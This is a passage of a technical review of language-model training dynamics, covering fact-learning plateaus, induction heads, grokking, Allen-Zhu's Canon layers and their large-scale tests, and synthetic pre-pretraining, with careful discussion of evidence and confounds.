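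The parallel could become a quantitative prediction. If the threshold at 163 million parameters lies between 0.01% and 0.1%, and falls with model size with the exponent of 1.152 that Gu and colleagues measured for facts, it would be about 76 times lower at 7 billion parameters and 155 times lower at 13 billion. Since the 7B model failed and the 13B model succeeded, the share of OLMo-2's training text that helps with comparisons would have to lie between those two thresholds, which differ only by a factor of two. Testing this would require locating the small model's threshold more precisely and then estimating that share. The estimate is hard to make because an article that mentions Brazil's area probably helps less than a sentence that matches the test question word for word.

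Until then, the parallel is a reasonable hypothesis. The small models were also trained on answers in the same format as the test, while the large ones had to learn the values from separate passages and learn to compare them. A 7B model could fail because it doesn't know the areas or because it can't compare them, and the regression doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Equal frequencies help one task and hinder another

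In a second set of small runs, Chan and colleagues chose text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and the models sooner learned to answer correctly. Learning was fastest when frequencies were equal in both the natural text and the synthetic sentences.

In Zucchet and colleagues' biography experiments, unequal frequencies shortened the early plateau in learning. Chan and colleagues reverse this result in their review of earlier work, saying that more balanced data shortens the plateau.

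A difference between the tasks could explain this. How often an invented person appears is unrelated to where that person was born, so unequal frequencies offer no shortcut, but they do give the model many chances to practise recall on the same few people. In the comparison task, unequal frequencies create a shortcut that is right often enough to be worth learning, and the model later has to abandon it. The comparison test also covers every pair of countries, including rare ones, and Zucchet and colleagues had found that equal frequencies are best once a model is learning about individuals. Neither study tested this explanation.

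To equalize the frequencies, Chan and colleagues had to select different passages, for instance fewer about American politics and more about Madagascar. They warn that this change of subject matter could have affected the results.

The two experiments lead to opposite predictions about whether a large model would benefit from more balanced text. The direction of an intervention's effect thus depends on the task even among models with fewer than 200 million parameters, and there are no large runs with altered frequencies to test which prediction is right.

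### How abrupt learning can produce a smooth curve

Published loss curves for large models generally decline smoothly, without a long flat stretch like the one in the biography experiments. Individual facts could still have plateaus if a model learns them at different times.

Suppose that a model learns each fact suddenly, once it has encountered it m times. Number the facts from most to least common, and let the share of mentions that belong to fact k be

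p_k = c/k², with c = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

After t mentions of facts in total, fact k has come up about p_k·t times, so the model has learned every fact for which ct/k² is at least m. The last of these is number

K(t) = √(ct/m)

The unlearned share is the probability that the next mention concerns a fact the model doesn't know yet. It is the sum of p_k over all k greater than K, which is approximately

U(t) ≈ c/K(t) = √(cm/t)

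The unlearned share therefore falls in inverse proportion to the square root of training time. With m = 30, the model has learned 7 facts after 3,000 mentions, 15 after 12,000 and 31 after 48,000, and the unlearned share falls from about 8% to 4% to 2%. Each new fact removes about 1/k of what remains, so the steps would be obvious on a graph at first but too small to see by the thousandth.

*Learning Curve Theory* (2021) gives the general rule that if the frequency of the kth most common item falls as k^−(1+β), the error falls as t^(−β/(1+β)). When β = 1, the error falls as 1/√t. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses the same idea of a boundary that moves from common to rare items as training continues.

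If all the facts in the example were equally common, they would reach their thirtieth mention together, and the average would show one plateau and one drop, much like the biography curves. The change is less abrupt if one encounter is enough to learn a fact. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), the unlearned share of K equally common items then declines exponentially, as e^(−t/K).

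The derivation shows that hidden plateaus are possible, but a smooth loss curve isn't evidence for them. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives a power law in training time, with an exponent of 1/3, from the softmax function and the standard loss, without assuming unequal frequencies. The assumption of sudden learning may also be wrong. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that a game-playing program reduced its errors on common board positions first, as the theory predicts, but errors rose gradually from common to rare positions, with no sharp boundary.

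### One shared plateau or many separate ones

Zucchet and colleagues instead attribute their plateau to the slow formation of one recall route that serves every fact. If the route takes until time t₀ and earlier encounters leave nothing behind, the formula becomes

U(t) ≈ √(cm/(t − t₀))

once t is well past t₀, and the unlearned share stays at 1 before that. This predicts a single plateau near the start of training, even when frequencies are very unequal. Much later, t₀ is small compared with t and the two formulas give nearly the same curve, so only early checkpoints can tell them apart.

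The checkpoints would have to be very early to show the model building the route. A default biography run ended after about a billion tokens, whereas the first public OLMo-2 checkpoints come after 3 to 9 billion. A model trained on ordinary text might build the route more slowly, because facts make up less of the text, or faster, because other tasks also require attention to names.

Another test is to introduce a rare fact late in training. If every fact has its own plateau, the first few encounters should have little effect. If the plateau comes from forming a shared route, and that route already exists, the model should improve from the first encounter. OLMo did so on average when Chang, Park and colleagues inserted invented facts into its training data. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) takes this result as a sign that learning is gradual and not emergent, but the result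 doesn't show whether the route formed gradually.

Loss curves for individual tokens give some support to the idea of separate changes. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five models with 124 million parameters on ordinary web text and tracked their predictions for a million individual tokens over 222 checkpoints. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly. These changes were largely the same in all five runs, even though each run started from different parameters and used the text in a different order. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were.

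A sudden change that recurs in every run can't come from the particular passage the model has just read. Chang, Tu and Bergen infer that models can learn some things only after they have learned others. They also found that models learn common tokens earlier, as the derivation assumes. But many learning curves went up as well as down, and the derivation doesn't account for forgetting. The early checkpoints were only about 3 million tokens apart, close enough to reveal a biography-style plateau. However, the researchers sorted tokens by features such as frequency and part of speech, and did not separate out those that state facts about individuals.

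### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested facts specifically, in a much larger model, OLMo-7B. It used 160 facts at 40 checkpoints between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens, and again at the end of training. The model first reached 80% accuracy on a group of facts mostly about places, such as capitals and company headquarters, after about 105 billion tokens. For facts whose answer is a person's name, such as the director of a film, it took about 290 billion. The researchers suggest that names are harder because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more candidates to choose from.

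Different kinds of fact therefore reach the same accuracy at different times. This is expected if the model learned them separately, but it could also happen if a shared route formed before the first checkpoint and some facts then took longer than others. *LMEnt* (2025) has the same limitation, because its 1-billion-parameter model had already learned some facts by the first test, after 20,000 steps. The model went on learning and forgetting facts until the end of training.

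Hakimi and colleagues also traced which of OLMo-7B's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units in its attention layers) contributed to each answer. The number of contributing heads grew from 113 to 423. Heads that contributed to many kinds of token were fairly stable, while those that contributed only to particular answers changed a lot. The overlap in answer-specific heads between the last two checkpoints in the study was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But those checkpoints are almost 1.9 trillion tokens apart, so the low overlap doesn't mean that the heads change quickly.

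The biography models' attention patterns stayed stable during fine-tuning, whereas OLMo-7B seems to combine a stable general part with a specialized part that keeps changing. The general part might correspond to the shared recall route, but the two studies measured different things. Also, the method used for OLMo-7B shows which heads contribute but doesn't test the effect of changing them.

None of this establishes whether the biography plateau occurs in ordinary pretraining. A direct test would need closely spaced checkpoints from the first few billion tokens, a set of facts sorted by frequency, and a no-knowledge baseline for each type of fact that accounts for what a model could guess from a real name. If the loss on common and rare facts stayed near the baseline and then began to fall at the same time, that would support a shared route, while a much earlier fall for common facts would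 support separate plateaus.

### Induction heads

The best-known pattern found in both small and large models is a form of recall from context. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head attends to the token after the earlier A and makes B more likely to come next. This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each position, and the second, the induction head, uses that information to locate B.

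Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers and found that induction heads formed in a short period early in training, in models of every size with more than one layer. In the same period, the models became much better at using context, as measured by the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a passage. This change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades its evidence by model size. Small models became worse at using context when their induction heads were disabled. For large models the evidence is mainly correlational, and the paper argues that similar behaviour at all sizes probably has the same cause.

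Later work has confirmed that the heads occur in larger models and has made their timing predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and added Pythia checkpoints of up to 7 billion. The number of steps before induction heads appear is approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

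where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference over a 140-fold range.

This quantitative regularity holds across sizes, and no comparable one has yet been found for the biography plateau. The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed times comes from runs that had already finished, so it isn't a successful forecast. The regularity also explains why OLMo is of little use here. By the first OLMo checkpoint that Aoyama and colleagues considered, the model had seen 4 billion tokens and had probably already formed its induction heads.

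The formula comes from natural text, and a synthetic task would have given the wrong sign for its sequence-length term. Aoyama and colleagues found that longer sequences make induction heads appear after fewer steps, but a 2025 study by Zucchet and others found that longer sequences delay learning on a synthetic task of recall from context. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer sequence makes the right token harder to find, but in natural text it also adds repeated pairs to learn from and tokens to each step. The synthetic task mainly captures the first effect, while the other two seem to dominate in natural text.

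The mechanism also appears to stay about the same size. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found between 3 and 11 induction heads in models with 124 million to about 1 billion parameters, although the total number of heads ranged from 128 to 384.

It is still unclear how much induction heads contribute to large models' use of context. Aoyama and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt, who attribute learning from a few examples in the prompt to a different set of heads, called function vector heads. This doesn't directly contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured how loss falls over the course of a passage rather than how well models learn a task from examples. But the small-model findings about the existence and timing of induction heads hold up better in large models than the broader claim about what the heads do.

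### Grokking

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing from it. Power and colleagues discovered it in a two-layer Transformer trained on a small set of algorithmic problems. The network learned its training examples, did poorly on new ones for a long time, and then improved sharply. Experiments like this typically repeat a small dataset hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a large language model sees most of its text about once.

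Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. They report a local form, in which the loss on different groups of training passages settled at different times and accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later. The delay was longer for passages that the model learned later. They did not find grokking in its original form, in which a model fits most of the training data at one time and generalizes later.

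To apply the idea to pretraining, Li and colleagues had to change its definition. They count a passage as memorized once its loss is low and stays close to its final value. They note that a model can reach a low loss on a passage before being trained on it, by generalizing from similar text. They measure the later improvement, after some instruction tuning, on benchmark questions that a program matched to the passages by similarity. The original experiments used the same type of problem for training and testing. In Li and colleagues' study, a delay could simply mean that answering a question about chemistry is harder than predicting the next word of a chemistry text.

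The grouping also makes the rise in accuracy look sharp. The researchers sorted benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to consistently answer them correctly, so each group's accuracy has to rise around that point. The grouping doesn't determine how long the delay is.

The proposed mechanism has only correlational support. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a passage had settled, related passages increasingly used the same experts, and the correlations between this similarity and benchmark accuracy were stronger than 0.92 in magnitude. But these correlations use at most ten checkpoints, and with so few, two quantities that both change steadily during training will often correlate this strongly even if neither causes the other.

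The study is therefore evidence that benchmark performance can keep improving after the loss on some training text has levelled off. It doesn't show that a large model first memorises examples and later switches to a general solution, as small networks do on algorithmic problems. A more direct test would mix some problems of one type into ordinary pretraining text, hold out others, and compare the loss on the two sets at closely spaced checkpoints.

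## Predictions from synthetic tasks tested by training larger models

Researchers have to train large models with and without a change in architecture or data mix to find out whether the change helps. The strongest test of a synthetic task is whether researchers can use it to predict the result before training those models.

In 2024, Michael Poli and colleagues made an early attempt at such predictions with a method called mechanistic architecture design (MAD). They scored network architectures on small synthetic tasks, such as recall and compression, and then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Architectures with better synthetic scores tended to reach a lower perplexity on real text when trained with the same amount of computation. The method favoured hybrid architectures, which combine attention with other kinds of layer.

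Such scores depend on the choice of tasks. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers, Mamba models and hybrids with about 150 million parameters each on two retrieval tasks. Hybrids needed the least data to learn to reproduce the tokens that followed a given pair earlier in the input, but Transformers did best at naming the position of a given token. Someone who tested only one of these skills could therefore choose a different architecture depending on which one they tested.

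### Five tasks and one design

In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu compared architectures on five tasks, each meant to isolate one skill:

- Depo gives the links of a chain in random order and asks where a certain number of steps leads. Given C→A, B→C and A→B, two steps from A lead to C.
- Brevo gives a network of dependencies and asks for everything that one item depends on, in a valid order.
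- Capo measures how much a model stores from invented biographies after seeing each person 100 times.
- Mano asks for the result of nested sums, differences and products, calculated modulo 23.
- Lano asks the model to generate sequences that obey an artificial grammar.

The model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Most of the models had fewer than 100 million parameters, but some used for Capo had up to 500 million.

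Allen-Zhu used these tasks to develop Canon layers. In a Transformer, only attention moves information between positions, even when a token just needs something from the token before it. A Canon layer makes such short transfers directly, by adding a weighted sum of the current vector and the three preceding ones:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector at position t, the w's are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A Canon layer is a short convolution, like the one built into Mamba, with the original vector added back. Suppose one entry has the values 2, 1, 0 and 4 at the current position and the three before it, with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Its new value is 2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 3.1. Canon layers can go before and inside both the attention layer and the feed-forward layer.

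On the hardest version of Depo, with up to 16 steps, an ordinary Transformer failed completely, while one with Canon layers reached high accuracy. Allen-Zhu attributes this to learning dynamics, in which models learn one-step questions first, then two-step questions, and so on. In some runs, Canon layers didn't change how quickly a model learned one-step questions but greatly sped up the later stages. Adding Canon layers to only the first block gave a small part of the benefit. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that Canon layers give error signals a direct route back to earlier tokens, whereas attention first has to learn which tokens to use. Zucchet and colleagues give a similar explanation for the biography plateau. An ordinary Transformer might reach the same accuracy with unlimited training, so the prediction for larger models is that Canon layers make them learn faster.

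### The larger runs

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tests this with 64 new runs on ordinary text. The models have 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. One run at the largest size took about 40,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000. Sixteen of the runs compare Transformers with and without Canon:

| Parameters, tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU accuracy | Tokens saved |
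|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving in many subjects. Allen-Zhu calculated the saving as 1 − t/T, where t is the number of tokens at which the Canon model first reached the ordinary model's final MMLU accuracy, and T is the number of tokens in the ordinary model's whole run. For the largest models, smoothing the curve or moving the target accuracy by a percentage point gives savings from 25.5% to 33.9%. For the smallest models, on 1 trillion tokens, moving the target gives savings from 21% to 46%.

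The saving could be an underestimate. The learning rate was still declining when the Canon model reached the target, and a run planned to end there would have lowered it sooner, which usually improves the result. But Canon layers also make each training step slower. The original implementation added about 13% to the time per step, so training on 30% fewer tokens would take about 20% less time.

The synthetic tasks had predicted the direction of the effect but not its size, and Allen-Zhu lists the 30% saving as a new result. The small experiments did not indicate that the difference between failing and solving Depo would correspond to 1.8 points on MMLU.

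There is good evidence that Canon raises benchmark scores. In all eight comparisons at the same size, length and learning rate, the Canon model had the higher average over the 13 benchmarks. If Canon made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. But the runs within each setting shared a random seed and data order, so they were not fully independent, and no run tested a second seed.

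Selecting learning rates is a smaller problem. Allen-Zhu trained each model at the two or three rates that did best in a wider search, and the table uses the best score on each benchmark. But even the worst Canon run in each setting beat the best ordinary run on the 13-benchmark average. The ordinary models also seem to have been well tuned, since the one with 8 billion parameters scored 2.5 points higher than a comparable model Nvidia trained on the same data.

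The larger runs tested Canon layers together with a change in position encoding, so they do not isolate the effect of the layers. Transformers commonly encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, a method called RoPE. The ordinary models rotated all dimensions of these vectors, while the Canon models rotated only a quarter. Allen-Zhu had found that Canon layers with this reduced rotation worked best on the synthetic tasks.

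### The scorecard

The other 48 runs concern three recurrent architectures, which Allen-Zhu calls linear models: Mamba2, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet (GDN). Their fixed-size memory keeps the cost of processing a token from growing with the length of the text. Part 4.2 includes a scorecard of seven findings from the synthetic tasks, condensed here:

| Synthetic finding | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
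|---|---|---|
| Canon improves Transformers | no clear gain | yes |
| With Canon, RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions works better on long inputs | yes | yes, for the complete recipe |
| Canon helps GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | not visible | in almost every case |
| With Canon, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | matches, but within the noise | yes |
| Low-rank output gates improve GLA and GDN | not visible | yes, in unreported runs |
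| Linear models are poor at retrieval from context | yes, but less convincingly | yes |
| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly than Transformers | all models fail at two steps | no model is reliably above chance |

The finding about long inputs has only partial support. With 5,000 tokens of background text, more than the Transformers had seen at once in training, ordinary models retrieved a stated fact at most 2.6% of the time, while Canon models did so 27% to 70% of the time. But none of the large Canon models used RoPE on all dimensions, so the runs can't show whether using it on a quarter of the dimensions caused the difference.

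The linear models' gains followed the predicted order less consistently than the scorecard suggests. GLA, GDN and Mamba2 already had a short convolution, and Allen-Zhu measured the gain from adding further Canon layers. GLA's average over the 13 benchmarks rose by 2.8, 1.2 and 0.4 points at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and GDN's by 1.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Mamba2 gained 1.2 points at 3 billion, more than GDN, and essentially nothing at the other two sizes. Training loss fits the prediction better, because Canon layers lowered it most for GLA and least for Mamba2 at every combination of model size and learning rate.

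For GLA and GDN, the benchmark gains also shrink as the models grow. GLA's token savings fall too, from 62% to 40% to 24%. The Transformers show no such trend, but three sizes are too few to predict results for a much larger model. In some earlier comparisons, the advantages of new optimizers also shrank as models grew.

#### Two kinds of memory

The comparison of GLA with GDN is more surprising, because it suggests that a popular mechanism may do less than its complexity implies. Both models store pairs of a key k and a value v in a matrix S, which they update at every token:

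GLA: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ

GDN: Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

GLA fades old content at rates set by αₜ and adds the new pair. GDN first looks up what the memory holds for the key, then writes only a correction, with strength βₜ. Without the additional Canon layers, GDN led GLA at every size, by up to 1.1 points on the 13-benchmark average. Adding the layers brought the two within 0.3 points of each other, and their training-loss curves nearly coincided. Allen-Zhu concludes that GDN's correction may mainly help the model use information from neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers supply more simply.

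GDN still led GLA by a point on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. The large runs used improved versions of both, with the same amount of memory and the same division of parameters. That makes the comparison fairer, but these are not exactly the models from the synthetic tasks.

It is also unclear whether this result counts as a prediction, because the papers alone don't establish that the synthetic comparison of GLA and GDN came before the large one. Part 4.1 first appeared in May 2025, but Allen-Zhu added the GDN experiments only after the version that NeurIPS accepted, and the current text refers to the results of the larger runs in the same discussion. The order is clearer for Canon in Transformers, because the synthetic result was public in May 2025 and Allen-Zhu released the large Transformers in July, although some of their training may have overlapped with the earlier work.

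The improved versions of GLA and GDN use low-rank output gates, which rescale a recurrent layer's output with far fewer parameters than the original gates. Allen-Zhu says these gates helped first on synthetic tasks and then in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu has not published either set of comparisons, so this does not yet count as a successful prediction.

#### Retrieval and two-step questions

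Transformers retrieved facts much more accurately than linear models when unrelated text separated the facts. The test prompt gave the birth years of five invented people, with unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements, and the model had to give the first person's birth year. Without the unrelated text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, Transformers scored at least 99.5%, while linear models scored as low as 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters and between 94.9% and 98.2% at 8 billion. With 2,000 tokens, both of the largest Transformers stayed above 97%, while the best linear model of that size scored 68.2%.

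Standard benchmarks did not show this gap. GLA and GDN with Canon scored higher than the Transformers on the 13-benchmark average. A common retrieval test did not show the gap either, because the sentence that models must find, about a "magic number", stands out from the surrounding text. All models scored at least 99.4% on this test with 500 tokens of text.

This prediction was fairly safe, though, because the gap had already appeared in the smaller runs on ordinary text, and other researchers had found that a Mamba2 model with 8 billion parameters was weak at looking up entries in a phone book. The new runs show that the weakness persists in three carefully matched architectures and appears even with short inputs. Pantazopoulos and colleagues provide independent support from synthetic tasks. In their first retrieval task, Transformers with RoPE learned from less data than either version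 of Mamba.

The last finding in the scorecard remains untested. The task meant to test it gives three people's birth years, then pairs each person with a new person born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of one of the new people without writing out any reasoning. Guessing among the three years would succeed 33.3% of the time. Even with no background text, only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did clearly better than guessing, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background text.

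With 1,000 questions, chance variation in the score is only about 1.5 percentage points, so 50% is not a lucky result, but a model could reach it by ruling out just one of the three years. The result weakly supports the prediction, because the linear models of the same size stayed near chance. It doesn't show whether the large differences on Depo at 8 or 16 steps would reappear in ordinary training.

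### Why smaller runs missed the gains

Before the large runs, Part 4.1 tested Canon in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Canon clearly improved some weak architectures, such as Transformers without position encoding, but did not clearly improve the standard Transformer. Allen-Zhu trained the standard Transformer with eight seeds and found that scores on individual benchmarks typically differed by 1 to 4 points between seeds. On two tests of extracting information from a document, the differences were 8 and 9 points. This variation makes a one-point gain hard to detect from a single pair of runs.

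The larger runs used at least ten times as many tokens and better text, partly rewritten by language models so that the same facts appeared in varied forms. Either change could have made the gain visible, and Allen-Zhu acknowledges that the runs can't show which mattered.

Training each design with more seeds might also have worked. If an average score has a standard deviation of one point between seeds, a gain of one point is twice its standard error when there are eight runs of each design. Sixteen runs on 100 billion tokens take less computation than two runs of the same model on 1 trillion. The extra runs would help only if Canon's effect is already that large after 100 billion tokens, but they could then show whether the effect was absent or hidden by noise.

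### Whether the synthetic task is the better instrument

Allen-Zhu set out to check the synthetic tasks against ordinary pretraining, but came to think that, for comparing architectures, it made more sense to check pretraining against the synthetic tasks. Part 4.2 argues that ordinary runs at 100 billion tokens missed a real gain that the synthetic tasks had revealed. Even the largest runs were no use for comparing architectures on two-step questions, because almost every model was guessing. A larger run might solve that problem, but it would then recur with three-step questions. A synthetic run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours and gives the model enough examples to learn the skill.

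This is a convincing argument that synthetic tasks reveal differences that ordinary runs miss, but it doesn't show that those differences are the right ones. A bathroom scale that displays grams can still be off by five kilograms. To check the synthetic tasks, researchers need cases where ordinary training also produces a clear result, and these runs don't yet include any for multi-step reasoning.

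This way of scoring predictions also risks counting only successes. If agreement in a large run confirms the synthetic result, and a lack of difference means that the large run was too insensitive, only a clear reversal can count against the synthetic task. One did occur, after Allen-Zhu had concluded in Part 4.1 that adding Canon layers to linear models never hurts. In the larger runs, Mamba2 with 1.3 billion parameters scored 2 to 3 points lower on MMLU with the added layers throughout the second half of training. Allen-Zhu calls this a genuine regression, but the claim that Canon never hurts is not in the scorecard.

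Two-step questions may be easier for models to learn than the results of the large runs suggest. The finished models that Balesni and colleagues tested could combine two facts from the prompt without written reasoning, though they had far more training than the models in the large runs, including fine-tuning on similar questions. Researchers could add such questions to ordinary pretraining text, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with arithmetic problems, and compare architectures once the models learn to answer them. This would keep most of the training data realistic while avoiding scores near chance.

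The same person, Allen-Zhu, made the predictions, ran the tests and compiled the scorecard. Others can check much of the work, because Allen-Zhu has published the training recipes, code, learning curves and results for all 64 runs, along with the weights of the 16 Transformers. The weights of the linear models are not public. Two much larger open models released since then, Inkling and Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, include short convolutions in somewhat different positions. Their developers evidently found the general idea useful, but using a component does not test the synthetic predictions.

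Finally, the successful predictions are about which architecture does better. Allen-Zhu did not predict when a skill would appear in the larger models, how long a plateau would last or what shape a learning curve would have. The two training-loss curves that nearly coincide are close to such a result, but they show that two large models learn alike without showing that either learns like a small one.

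### Does the training text have to resemble language?

*An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (Ernest Davis, August 2024) strongly criticized Part 2.1, an earlier paper in the series. In Part 2.1, Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu trained a small Transformer on generated arithmetic problems and drew conclusions about how language models solve school mathematics. Davis wrote before Part 4.1 appeared, and the critique does not concern Canon layers.

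Davis objects that the problems are nonsense. One sentence refers to "each The Fresh Market's Ice Cream", and the sentences all follow nearly the same template. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so if seven children have 20 cookies each, they have two cookies in total. Real word problems require common sense, such as knowing that someone who sells milk has less milk afterwards. Davis also argues that a Transformer trained only on such text "is not a language model at all". Its successes show at most that a large language model might be able to do the same.

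The results for Canon layers are evidence against a broad version of this objection, that text must resemble language to show that one network learns faster than another. Depo looks even less like English than the arithmetic problems do, and Mano also uses arithmetic modulo 23. Yet results on these synthetic tasks correctly predicted that adding Canon layers would improve models trained on ordinary text.

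But Davis was objecting to a different inference. Part 2.1 was about how models solve mathematical problems, which depends on the problems they learn from. Problems that require no common sense can't show how a model uses it. The success of Canon layers doesn't strengthen Part 2.1's conclusions. The small effect that Bordt and Pawelczyk found when they added similar problems to ordinary text is more direct evidence about those conclusions.

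### When a benefit survives and its explanation does not

A prediction can also be correct without its explanation being tested. Allen-Zhu explained Canon's advantage by how models learn to answer questions with more and more steps. The larger models improved on general benchmarks, but almost all of them still failed at questions with two steps. Learning long chains faster therefore can't have directly caused those improvements, although the same mechanism may help with other skills.

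Research on synthetic pre-pretraining, in which a model trains briefly on synthetic sequences before ordinary text, includes a more direct test of an explanation. The sequences often come from k-Shuffle Dyck, a language of brackets in which every opening bracket has a later closing one but pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". Earlier experiments, with models of at most about a billion parameters, had found that starting with such sequences improved later learning. Researchers had suggested that a model learns about hierarchical structure from the brackets, and that this helps it learn grammar.

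In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested both the benefit of training on brackets before text and the explanation for it, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. After 500 steps on brackets and 21 billion tokens of text, average benchmark scores were 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points higher than without the brackets at 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In a longer run with 3 billion parameters, the model that started with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points. An equally long first phase on ordinary text brought almost no gain, so the additional training steps alone don't explain the benefit.

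The grammatical explanation did much worse. The researchers compared models of three sizes on four mixtures of text. The ability to recognize grammatical sentences improved by more than its ordinary fluctuation between checkpoints in only one of the 12 comparisons, while the ability to repeat a list from earlier in the text did so in seven. Sequences from a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, helped about as much as brackets, although the automaton's sequences have no grammar. A task of removing duplicate tokens lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points.

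Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore propose that the useful tasks teach a model to retrieve information from a specific earlier position. This idea fits the four synthetic tasks they tried, but they came up with it after seeing the results. It also doesn't explain why the brackets gave no improvement on one of the four text mixtures at 3 billion parameters. Most of their comparisons used a single run.

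In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) question whether training on synthetic data before text helps. They reproduced an earlier result, in which training a 400-million-parameter model on cellular automata before about 9 billion tokens of text lowered its perplexity by 5.4%. They then drew the initial token vectors from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 1. This improved the model trained only on text by 9.0%, and the advantage of the synthetic data disappeared. As with the learning rates in the recall experiments, an unfavourable setting had made one method look better than another.

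They also tested whether synthetic data are worth the computation they use. When every method had the same total budget, none of their synthetic tasks led to a lower loss on ordinary text than using the whole budget to train on that text, even when the text was so scarce that the model had to repeat it. Synthetic data helped when added to a fixed 50 or 100 million tokens of text. At 1 billion tokens, the scheme that worked best scaled each layer's starting weights to the layer's dimensions. The benefit of synthetic data disappeared under that scheme but persisted under the others they tried.

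The loss on the synthetic data rose as soon as training on text began, so the models were forgetting what they had just learned. Mixing the same amount of synthetic data evenly into the text prevented this, but did not clearly improve performance on the text. A model could still keep something useful after forgetting the details of the synthetic data. Stern and colleagues doubt that much survives, because when the first phase consisted of code, the loss on code also rose, even though code shares many words with ordinary text.

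The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Stern and colleagues rely mainly on loss, while Yamaguchi and colleagues report benchmark scores and don't claim a lower loss. Their models also differ in optimizer, data and size. Stern and colleagues' largest model had 881 million parameters, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting values. So nobody has tested whether changing the starting values, which removed the gain at 400 million parameters, would also remove the gains at 3 and 7 billion.
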